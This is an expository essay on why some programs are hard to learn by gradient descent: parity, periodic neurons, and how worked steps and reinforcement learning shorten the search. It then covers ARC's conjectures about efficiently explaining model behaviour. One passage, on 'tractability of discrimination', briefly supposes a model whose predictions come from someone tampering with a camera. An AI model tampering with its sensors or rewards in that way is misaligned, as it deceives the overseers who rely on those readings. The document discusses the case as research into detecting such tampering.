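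Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath introduced the information exponent for targets of the form g(w·x), where x is a Gaussian input with n coordinates and w is a hidden direction. The function g can be written as a sum of uncorrelated polynomials, starting with t, t² − 1 and t³ − 3t, and the exponent p is the lowest degree that appears in the sum. A neuron that starts in a random direction overlaps with w by only about 1/√n, and the initial signal is proportional to that overlap raised to the power p − 1. For n = 100, this gives about 0.01 when p = 3 and 0.0001 when p = 5. A learner needs about n^(p−1) examples to detect a signal of this size, so p plays much the same role as k does in parity.

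Gradient descent can fail because the signal is too faint, even when there is only one candidate function. The statistical query bound shows only that each learner fails on some parity, which may differ between learners, so it does not explain why networks also fail on one fixed parity, such as the parity of all n bits. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, explained this failure for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, random Gaussian starting weights and a little Gaussian noise in each training step. They proved that for any fixed parity of s bits, training needs a number of steps exponential in s before it makes meaningful progress, although s + 1 neurons can compute the function exactly.

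The reason is that the slope is exponentially small at nearly all settings of the weights, so the noise dominates and the weights drift almost at random. Barak and colleagues ruled out this kind of blind wandering for small k. For networks of ordinary size, the theorem's constants make it apply only to parities of many hundreds of bits, while in practice training already fails at moderate sizes. Shoshani and Shamir also use a simplified measure of error to keep the mathematics tractable.

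### Solving for the bits instead

A learner that can work with individual examples avoids this difficulty if the labels are correct. Gaussian elimination then finds the hidden set in about n³ steps, using only slightly more than n examples, whatever the value of k.

| Bits | Relevant bits | Possible sets | Fewest statistical queries at τ = 0.1 | Steps for Gaussian elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
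| 50 | 3 | 19,600 | 98 | about 125,000 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.0 × 10^10 | 5.1 × 10^7 | about 125,000 |
| 100 | 20 | 5.4 × 10^20 | 2.7 × 10^18 | about 1,000,000 |

The statistical query bound still holds, but it does not apply to Gaussian elimination, which adds particular examples together and uses their exact bits. Averaging over many examples loses that information. Trained networks do not seem to learn to use elimination. Barak and colleagues found that their networks could still learn parities when 49% of the labels were wrong, and elimination fails at that level of noise.

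A second case is the periodic neuron, whose output is cos(2πγ w·x) for a hidden direction w in d dimensions. When the frequency γ is high, the output oscillates many times as x moves a short distance along w. The low-degree terms in its polynomial expansion have exponentially small coefficients, so the gradient gives almost no information about w. Earlier theorems show that gradient methods fail here even without noise.

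Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, found an efficient method that needs only d + 1 examples. It works in three stages:

1. From each label, the learner calculates γ w·x, except for its sign and an unknown whole number, because the cosine repeats.
2. Any d + 1 inputs in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, which the learner can compute. Applying the same relation to the values of γ w·x cancels out w and leaves one equation in which only the signs and whole numbers are unknown.
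3. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, a fast method for finding short vectors in a lattice, recovers these unknowns. Ordinary simultaneous equations then give w.

The LLL algorithm finds vectors that are short enough for this purpose, though not short enough to break lattice cryptography. Song and colleagues prove that the method works when the errors in the labels are below about e^(−d³), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For d = 10, that means more than 400 correct decimal places, while computers normally store about 16. For the same target, if the errors shrink only as a fixed power of 1/d, no efficient learner of any kind can do noticeably better than chance, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers.

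### Gradient descent that imitates other methods

Whether gradient descent can learn parity depends on the starting network and the training procedure. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) shows that, for any efficient learning algorithm, it is possible to construct a starting network, without knowing the target, that imitates the algorithm when trained on one example at a time. The network size and the number of training steps are polynomial, and the method tolerates a small amount of noise. Gradient descent set up this way can therefore learn parities by carrying out Gaussian elimination.

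Gradient descent is less powerful when each step uses the average over all examples instead of a single example. Abbe and Sandon prove that if each averaged step includes even exponentially small noise, gradient descent fails on random parities of n bits, with accuracy at most 1/2 + 2^(−n/10). This holds for any starting network of polynomial size, even after almost 2^(n/10) steps. Averaging makes the examples' contributions nearly cancel, whereas a single-example step reflects the details of that example.

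Most training falls between these two cases, because each step averages over a batch of b examples. According to *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), the outcome depends on b and on the precision ρ to which the computer rounds each slope. If b × ρ is below 1/8, gradient descent can imitate any learner that uses examples, given a suitable starting network. If b is well above log(n)/ρ², gradient descent can do no more than a statistical query learner. With ρ = 2^(−10), or about 0.001, the first condition holds for batches of fewer than 128 examples, and the second for batches well above a million times log(n). The outcome between these limits is unknown.

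These constructions have little to do with how people train networks. The starting network is in effect a computer that already contains the other learning algorithm, and gradient descent only moves it from one step to the next. Someone had to invent Gaussian elimination before anyone could build it into the weights. The theorems do show that any limit on gradient descent holds only for some choices of starting weights, precision and batch size.

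For premise 1, a long and expensive training run is therefore weak evidence that a task requires search. A network can spend most of its training at chance level on a parity with correct labels, though a student could solve the same problem with a page of algebra. If a constant share of the labels is wrong, the algebra fails and a long search may be unavoidable. The flat training curve looks much the same in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from it whether the search was unavoidable or only a result of using gradient descent.

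## How intermediate steps and prior knowledge shorten the search

Parity is hard for gradient descent because the label gives almost no signal until the learner has found every relevant bit. The same function becomes easy to learn if each example also includes some of the intermediate steps.

### Parity with the working shown

Suppose again that 10 of 50 bits matter. Each example now has nine labels instead of one: the parity of the first two relevant bits, then of the first three, and so on up to all ten. The learner does not know which bits these are, but it can find them in order:

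1. Test every pair of bits against the first label. There are 1,225 pairs, and only the right one matches on every example.
2. Add each of the other 48 bits to that pair in turn, and keep the one that gives the second label.
3. Go on in the same way, with 47 candidates for the fourth bit and finally 41 for the tenth.

That makes 1,225 + 48 + 47 + … + 41 = 1,581 candidates, compared with about 10^10 possible sets of ten bits. Twenty examples are nearly always enough, because a wrong candidate matches each label only half the time.

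| Bits | Relevant bits | Candidates with final labels only | Candidates with running parities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 19,600 | 1,273 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.0 × 10^10 | 1,581 |
| 100 | 20 | 5.4 × 10^20 | 6,561 |

The learner still uses brute force at each stage. It saves work because it can check a partial answer, like someone opening a safe that clicks at each correct number.

This method also works with statistical queries, which return approximate averages instead of individual examples. At a tolerance of 0.1, it needs one query per candidate, or 1,581 in total, while a learner with only final labels needs at least 51 million. With more examples, the method works even when a quarter of the labels are wrong, whereas Gaussian elimination fails with that much noise.

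### From parity to any efficient program

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that neural networks can benefit in this way. They split the parity of half the input bits into a tree of two-bit parities and trained the network on the correct result of every sub-task. During training, the network also receives the correct earlier results as inputs to each new step (teacher forcing). After training, it must use its own earlier results, but the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of error at each step. If each of 1,000 steps fails once in a million times, the final answer is wrong at most once in a thousand times.

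A simple recurrent network trained with these labels learns parity in a polynomial number of steps, while gradient descent on the full average needs an exponential number when it has only the final labels. Wies and colleagues saw a similar gap in transformers. On 32-bit inputs, where there are about 600 million possible sets of 16 relevant bits, a transformer learned easily from sub-task labels but had learned nothing without them after more than two million steps.

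The theorem extends to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Such a function has a polynomial-size circuit, and the output of each gate can serve as a sub-task label. A simpler learner than the one in the theorem shows how much these labels shorten the search. For each gate in a circuit with 100 inputs and 900 gates, it tests every AND and OR of two earlier values and every NOT of one. This takes about 330 million tests, whereas searching for the whole circuit at once would mean considering about 10^4817 combinations of the same options. Under the usual cryptographic assumptions, some polynomial-time functions have no efficient learner that sees only the final outputs.

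In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) studied a one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate parities, called a chain of thought, before its answer. With teacher forcing and somewhat more than d² examples of d bits, the transformer learns any parity of k bits in one gradient step. If bits are +1 and −1, the product of a two-bit parity and its two input bits is always 1, while its product with any other pair averages about 0. The useful part of the gradient therefore shrinks only as 1/d², however large k is.

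Kim and Suzuki also removed teacher forcing, so that the transformer had to build on its own earlier steps. It then needs log₂ k gradient steps for k relevant bits, or five steps for 32 bits. Training still compares every step with the correct intermediate parity, so the transformer does not have to learn how to break the problem into steps. Training also uses extra unlabelled inputs to detect when an early step is not yet working, and blocks the later steps until it is. The rule for combining two bits into a parity is built into the architecture, so the transformer only has to learn which bits to combine.

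In experiments where 32 of 64 bits were relevant, a transformer trained only on final answers did no better than chance. A transformer trained on the intermediate steps, but without teacher forcing or the check on early steps, got better at the steps but never learned to predict the answer. With either teacher forcing or the check added, the transformer solved the problem.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the most general result. It considers a rule that takes a string of symbols, or tokens, and adds one more. Applying the rule T times produces a chain whose last token is the answer. A learner that sees whole chains can treat every token as a separate labelled example, so if it can efficiently find a rule that fits single steps, it can also learn the long computation. One example is a single neuron that takes its own recent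 outputs as input. Under cryptographic assumptions, this neuron is hard to learn from final answers alone, but linear programming, a standard efficient method for satisfying many linear inequalities, finds suitable weights from whole chains.

Joshi and colleagues then construct a class of rules that can express any program. Each rule imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that has a fixed number of internal states and reads and writes one symbol at a time. A table specifies what the machine does for each combination of state and symbol. With 100 states and three symbols, the table has 300 entries, and there are about 10^833 possible tables. A learner that sees every step of the computation copies each action into the table. The sample formula for finite sets of candidates shows that about 190,000 chains are enough for 99% accuracy with 99% probability, whether the program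 runs for a thousand steps or a million.

If the learner could search all the tables, the same number of examples would be enough with the answers alone. So for this class, the steps save computation rather than data. It is an open question how few worked chains a learner needs if it also has an unlimited supply of answers without steps.

### Waiting for the first success

In reinforcement learning, the model usually has to find the steps itself. Developers start with a base model, which has already learned to continue text, and have it attempt problems whose answers a computer can check. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average.

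Common training methods compare several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the method computes

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (spread of rewards in the group).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero, so the problem contributes nothing to training, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, all 16 attempts fail about 98% of the time.

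Prior knowledge helps by raising p. A base model that has read many proofs does not try random strings of letters when it needs a new one. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this advantage with a coverage coefficient,

C = the largest value of (probability of a response under the best policy) / (its probability under the base model),

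where the best policy earns a high reward without moving too far from the base model. If the base model writes the right proof once in a million attempts and the best policy nearly always writes it, C is about a million. A low C means good coverage.

Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm may have to draw about C samples from the model, up to a limit that depends on the penalty for moving away from the base model. In the hard case, only one response earns a high reward. The algorithm can sample until it finds that response or search through adjusted versions of the model, which takes time exponential in the number of adjustable parameters. The only other option is to have a sizeable share of all possible responses graded.

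The number of graded responses can be far smaller than C. The paper's algorithm samples many pairs of responses but requests grades only for pairs that differ in ways earlier pairs did not cover. Good coverage is therefore necessary to keep computation low, but not to keep the number of grades low. The theorem assumes a simplified model, in which training adjusts little more than the last layer, and an algorithm that learns about the model only by sampling from it. A method that inspected the model's weights might do better.

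Exploring one token at a time can also reduce the computation needed. Suppose the base model chooses the right token with probability 1/2 at each of 50 steps. It then writes the whole response correctly about once in 10^15 attempts, but at each step the best policy is at most twice as likely as the base model to choose any given token. Foster and colleagues show that the computation can depend on this per-token ratio if the best policy also has a suitable token-by-token form.

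### New abilities or better odds

If training can reinforce only what a model already produces, it may never teach the model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started a long dispute about this with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Which model scores higher can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

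Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better on a single attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. The researchers checked 25 very hard problems by hand and found that the base model had written at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses did not explain its lead. Models that learned from a stronger model's written solutions did gain new abilities.

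*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. It proposes counting an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and argues that training does promote correct reasoning.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence for new abilities. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so the solutions could not have been in any model's training data. On one family of 100 test puzzles, the base model failed all 128 attempts at each, which suggests an average success rate below about one in 4,000. Training with a pass-or-fail reward did not help. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed, and switched back to pass-or-fail after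 about 100 training steps. For about another 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. The success rate then rose quickly to nearly 100%.

A few example solutions can have a similar effect. Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these problems, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by half a point.

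Training might also build new abilities by combining old ones. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a game of combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target value. The trained models could also solve problems with more numbers and with forms of expression they had not practised, though they remained weak on some deeply nested ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that training combines sub-tasks the model can solve into solutions that the base model lacked. But in the algebra problems of *Select and Improve* (2026), models that could solve each part separately learned to chain three to five parts only if they had first seen worked examples with two.

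Two studies from October 2026 suggest that ordinary training mostly raises a model's chance of solving problems it could already sometimes solve. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with their starting models, which all already wrote long chains of thought. Most of the gains came from finishing within the length limit or making fewer mistakes. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. When Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, about five still showed a real difference.

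In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write most of each solution, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top-ranked next tokens differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training on 120 competition problems. Just making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35%.

Changing a few tokens can still save an enormous amount of search. If a solution depends on ten choices and the base model gets each one right a tenth of the time, it gets all ten right once in 10 billion attempts. The base model could in principle produce the solution, but it would take too many attempts to be practical. For premise 1, how much search a solution takes matters more than whether the ability counts as new. These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may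 differ for larger systems or longer training.

### Rewarding steps and rewarding answers

Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. If only the final answer earns a reward, the first success takes 1,024 full attempts on average. If a checker marks each step immediately and the model can retry it, the whole solution takes about 20 single-step attempts. With 50 steps, it takes about 10^15 full attempts or 100 single-step attempts.

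Rewards for steps can have a smaller advantage over rewards for answers than they do in this example. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that if the data cover good solutions well enough, learning from outcomes requires at most polynomially more data than learning from rewards for steps as the number of steps grows. That condition rules out the worst cases in the example, where successful solutions hardly ever appear. The theorem concerns only the amount of data, so learning from outcomes may still take much more computation.

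Jia and colleagues also show that outcomes can be used to reward individual steps. Suppose the model finishes a partial solution correctly in 30 of 100 trials, and in 45 of 100 after one more step. That step has raised the chance of success by 0.15, which can serve as its reward. If both counts are zero, the reward is zero too, so the model gets no guidance from this method until a trial succeeds.

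Including easier problems in training can shorten the search. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small transformer that has to follow a path through a network of points and is rewarded only for reaching the right endpoint. If enough of the training problems need few steps, the transformer provably learns to move from point to point, and the same method works on longer paths. As the share of short problems falls to zero, learning becomes infeasible. People can understand the method the transformer learns, although it was never rewarded for showing the steps.

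### Where the steps come from

Premise 1 is that people can find some valuable programs only by search. These results weaken it wherever someone can supply useful steps. They also suggest that explanation and capability need not conflict. A developer who collects clear worked solutions may be able to train a model with less computation than a rival who collects only answers, and can also check the model's steps. However, the steps may not explain everything. A complete record of a circuit's gate values is very helpful to a learner but may not explain why the circuit works.

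Someone or something also has to find the intermediate steps first. The parity theorems assume a teacher who already knows the hidden bits, and Cai and colleagues needed a stronger model to supply the steps. If that model learned by a long search, teaching its solutions to other models spreads the computation across more models but does not remove it. Sun and colleagues did not need a teacher because a program can pass some tests before it passes all of them. Their approach would not work for a parity function, which gives no partial credit.

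The intermediate steps of a pseudorandom function are extremely useful, but no efficient method can recover them from the answers. In the tree construction, the value for the input 101 is G₁(G₀(G₁(k))), and the first intermediate step is the seed G₁(k). Anyone who sees that seed can compute the function for every input that begins with 1. A second worked example, for an input that begins with 0, includes G₀(k), which is enough to compute the rest of the function.

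If an efficient procedure could produce helpful steps from inputs and outputs alone, a learner could run it, learn from the steps, and so learn the pseudorandom function efficiently. That is impossible if pseudorandom functions exist. This holds even if the procedure produces different steps from the ones in the tree, because the argument covers any steps that make the function learnable.

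## Whether explaining a program costs more than finding it

Worked steps can make a program much easier to find, but according to premise 2, explaining it afterwards may take far more work than finding it did. ARC is betting that this is wrong, at least for neural networks.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. A phenomenon here is a result that a first analysis gets wrong, such as a search algorithm that solves 99% of random problems when a rough calculation suggests 1%. Mathematicians and physicists nearly always explain such results eventually. Nobody can yet do the same for a large language model. People can measure GPT-5.6's success rate on randomly generated mathematics problems, but they cannot work it out from the model's weights.

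The second bet contradicts premise 2. If an explanation costs as much as training, a cautious developer pays twice as much as a careless one, but if it costs a trillion times as much, the cautious developer can't afford it.

### Searching for both at once

Christiano argued for the second bet in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022). Suppose researchers had a formal definition of an explanation and a program that checks proposed ones. Finding an explanation would then be a search with a clear score, much like training.

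The simplest hope is that explanations are no larger than the models they explain. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so one might hope to explain a simple behaviour, such as the correlation between "happy" and "smile" in its output, with a formal argument no larger than that. No person could read such an argument, but a computer could search for it.

If a model takes b bits to write down, an exhaustive search has about 2^b candidates to try. There are also about 2^b possible explanations of at most b bits, so finding the right one takes no longer, provided that checking an explanation takes no more computation than testing a model. For local search, the argument must hold at each step, so whenever training changes the model slightly, it must be possible to update the explanation with a change no larger than that one. Gradient descent is harder to analyse, but Christiano thought an argument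 for local search would very plausibly extend to it.

### Gliders

Christiano then showed that explanations can be larger than the models they explain. His counterexample is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules fit into perhaps 200 bits. The glider, a well-known pattern of five live cells, reappears every four steps, shifted one square diagonally.

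In a hypothetical case, scientists can observe only two cells, A and B, 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each cell is alive 0.1% of the time. If the cells were independent, A would be alive and B alive 100 steps later about once in a million steps, but the scientists see this once in 10,000. They train a model that reproduces the readings, and it happens to do so by filling a large grid at random and applying the rules. The correlation arises because gliders travel from A to B, taking four steps per square.

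This explanation depends on a particular pattern that isn't specified in the rules. A glider is small, but another regularity might depend on a pattern of 250 cells, which takes 250 bits to describe. An exhaustive search for that pattern could take 2^50 (about 10^15) times as long as a search for the rules. The gap has no upper limit, because patterns can be any size.

Christiano answers by also counting the computation the model uses when it runs. A pattern can cause a noticeable correlation only if it appears fairly often in the model's grid. Suppose one cell in ten starts alive. The chance that a given block of nine cells forms a particular glider shape is then 0.1^5 × 0.9^4, or about 1 in 150,000, so a grid of a million cells starts with six or seven copies. A search that examines as many random cells as the model simulates will find gliders too. Christiano's revised conjecture is therefore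 that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. He called this plausible and knew of no clear counterexample.

Gliders are a favourable case because they form by chance. A trained network contains structure that would almost never appear in random weights, and running the network does not reveal how to describe it. For such structure, the conjecture still relies on the first argument, in which the explanation grows step by step with the model.

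### Two reasons for the same result

An explanation is most useful for safety if it separates cases that look the same from outside. A model might predict that a camera will show a smiling person because somebody will be standing there, or because somebody will tamper with the camera. Christiano uses "tractability of discrimination" for the conjecture that people can efficiently find a program that tells such cases apart. If they cannot, even unlimited correct labels would not be enough to train a model to report whether the person is really there.

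His hardest test case comes from prime numbers. By a theorem of Fermat, if N is prime, then a^N and a leave the same remainder on division by N, for every whole number a. A computer can therefore test N by choosing a value of a and comparing the two remainders. Lecture notes from MIT use the example of 91, which fails because 2^91 leaves the remainder 37 instead of 2. The number 341, which is 11 × 31, passes with a = 2 but fails with a = 3. Some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting one from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

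So a number can pass the test because it is prime or because of a coincidence among its factors. A small addition to the test distinguishes these cases. For N = 561, dividing 2^140 by N leaves a remainder of 67, and dividing its square, 2^280, leaves 1. If N were prime, only the remainders 1 and N − 1 would have squares that leave 1, so 561 cannot be prime. The improved test takes about as long as the original.

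Anyone who knows the trick can tell the two cases apart with little computation. ARC asks whether a mechanical procedure could turn the first test into the second without being given any number theory. People found the first efficient tests that reliably reject Carmichael numbers in the 1970s, more than three centuries after Fermat stated his theorem in 1640, although few people needed such a test before computers existed. Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms lack an efficient test to separate them, but he guessed there was only about a 20% chance that some general version of the conjecture is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

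### The no-coincidence principle

ARC's first bet is that explanations exist. This follows a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for the cause. They have explained real surprises of this kind, such as the fact that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1.

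In ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman proposed a formal version. It concerns reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs, so the circuit only rearranges the possible strings of bits. A reversible circuit C on 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

A random rearrangement would almost never have this property. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 2^(−n) chance of giving an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is about

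(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance, and the probability that all of them miss is about 10^(−445). Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

Neyman's conjecture is that a single efficient program V, the verifier, can recognise every such reason. V receives the circuit C and a string of advice, and either accepts or rejects. It must meet two conditions:

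- For every circuit with property P, some advice makes V accept, and the length of that advice is polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice acts as the explanation by pointing out structure in the circuit. Unlike a proof checker, V may accept some circuits that lack property P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n in no discernible pattern. By a calculation like the one above, it has about a 1/e (37%) chance of having P. V has to accept the circuits of this kind that have P, but the unchanged bits may be the only structure the advice can point to, in which case V will also accept those that lack P.

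This tolerance makes the conjecture much weaker. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means that every true statement of the form "this problem has no solution" has a short proof. Most complexity theorists do not believe that claim. The choice of property matters too. Neyman's group first considered ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input, but V could have checked those by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. Exceptions to property P are so rare that random trials would miss them.

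The evidence so far is thin. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the ones with property P had very obvious structure, but small circuits have little room for structure that isn't obvious. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. If the assumption holds, refuting any of those versions would refute the conjecture. The blogger awestover, in *refuting NCP*, expects the principle to hold for many "squishy systems", roughly those that can be compressed, but not in general.

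David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, describes a more awkward case. The Hadamard conjecture is that for every multiple of four, there is a square table of +1s and −1s with that many rows in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could not find any simple argument for it, even an informal one. If ARC's position is right, either the conjecture is false or it has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

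Even a proof of Neyman's conjecture would not settle premise 2, because it would show only that short advice exists, and finding that advice could still take an exhaustive search. For example, a 128-bit key accounts for every output of a pseudorandom function, but no efficient method can recover the key from the outputs. The length of an explanation is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it takes to find. This example does not refute the second bet, however, since anyone who found the program by searching for its key would already have the key.

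### Competing with random samples

ARC now tests its explanations by what they can predict. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. With 1/ε² inputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Neyman states the matching sampling principle, which holds that an explanation makes it possible to do at least as well without sampling. For every network architecture there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation at most a constant factor longer than the weights. Given both, and any ε, G should meet three requirements:

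- It takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output.
- It is mechanistic.

ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, G's estimate must never rely on the assumption that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones. Suppose a program has 30 input bits, a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and 100 trial inputs all give 1. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^30, or about one ten-millionth, because it would change the estimate only for the 100 inputs tested, out of about a billion. If the program outputs 1 every time, there should be a reason, and G can give the right answer only when the explanation includes that reason.

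An explanation could just state the average, which would defeat the purpose. Neyman therefore adds a second input, which sets the question, and judges G by its average error over random questions. There are far too many questions for the explanation to list the answers.

He also gives a version that limits the time needed to find the explanation. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that takes at most a constant multiple of the training time and produces a good enough explanation. This is a nearly exact statement of the second bet. The explaining algorithm uses the same random choices as the training algorithm and follows the whole run, partly because cryptography could disguise the structure of a finished program.

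Mike Winer, another researcher at ARC, illustrates the difference between the two kinds of estimate with the Liouville function λ. It is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 for the rest. Since 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the whole numbers up to 2^30.

A sampler computes λ for m random numbers and divides the total by m. A mechanistic estimator starts from two assumptions: that λ is +1 about half the time, and that its value for one number gives no information about its value for another. The estimate therefore begins at 0, and each value that the estimator computes moves it by only 1/2^30. After m values, the two estimates are

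sampled: (sum of the m values)/m

mechanistic: (sum of the m values)/2^30.

With m = 10,000, the sampler's error is typically about 0.01. If the values of λ behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, so the mechanistic estimate is roughly 300 times more accurate.

The estimate could have been badly wrong if the assumptions had been false. Mathematicians had already proved the first, and Winer noted that the second was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has since proved that hypothesis with the company's model Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The hypothesis implies that the sum of λ grows at most slightly faster than the square root of the number of terms, much as a sum of coin tosses would.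 ARC does not expect a proof for every assumption of this kind, but it claims that whenever one fails, there is a reason, which somebody could give to the estimator as advice.

For rare events, an explanation can save far more work. Neyman imagines a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply the estimates to get 10^(−18). Without that knowledge, they would need about 10^18 samples to see a single case.

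ARC's best result so far concerns wide networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons with Gaussian inputs. In these networks, every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. The paper's method, cumulant propagation, works through the network one layer at a time, tracking statistics called cumulants. These include the mean and variance of a unit, the covariance of two units, and similar measures for larger groups.

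A small circuit shows why the method needs more than means. Consider (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3) with random bits. Each bracket is 1 a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives the circuit a 1/16 chance of outputting 1. The true chance is 1/8 because x2 appears in both brackets, and the covariance between the brackets captures this. In a network, the method tracks more cumulants when it has more time. With 1,000 units per layer and as much time as 10 million samples would take, it would track means, variances and covariances, and a few higher cumulants. The theorem covers average accuracy over random weights as the layers become very wide. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve on its algorithms for these networks.

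Random networks are the easy case because they have no learned structure to explain. In 2025 ARC had partial results for two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use learned structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Christiano accepts that ARC cannot yet explain even the tiny AlgZoo networks to its own standard.

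### Programs that happen to work

Wolfram doubts that most trained programs have the kind of explanation people hope for. *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (August 2024) describes experiments with systems much simpler than neural networks. One is a grid of black and white cells. Each position uses one of two fixed rules to set its colour from the cells in the row above, and training chooses which one. The goal is for the pattern that grows from a single black cell to survive for exactly 50 steps. Training flips one rule choice at random and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse.

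This crude method succeeds, and different runs find different solutions, most of which have no mechanism that Wolfram can identify. A person can construct a simple solution by putting a single copy of the second rule in the right place, but training normally misses it. This weakens Rudin's argument that some model among many equally good ones is probably understandable, because such a model may exist without training ever reaching it.

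Wolfram compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. Someone who asks why the wall has a certain pattern can learn only that those stones happened to fit. Training similarly assembles pieces of complicated computation that happen to give the right results, and forcing it to use understandable pieces would make it much less powerful. But Wolfram says that even a very complicated process contains "pockets" of regular behaviour, which might support some general laws.

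Wolfram's evidence is mostly that he looked at pictures of the trained systems and saw no mechanism. That is a reason to doubt that people will find a readable explanation. But Wolfram and ARC could both be right, because ARC would accept an explanation as large and unreadable as the network itself, as long as an estimator could use it to make accurate predictions.

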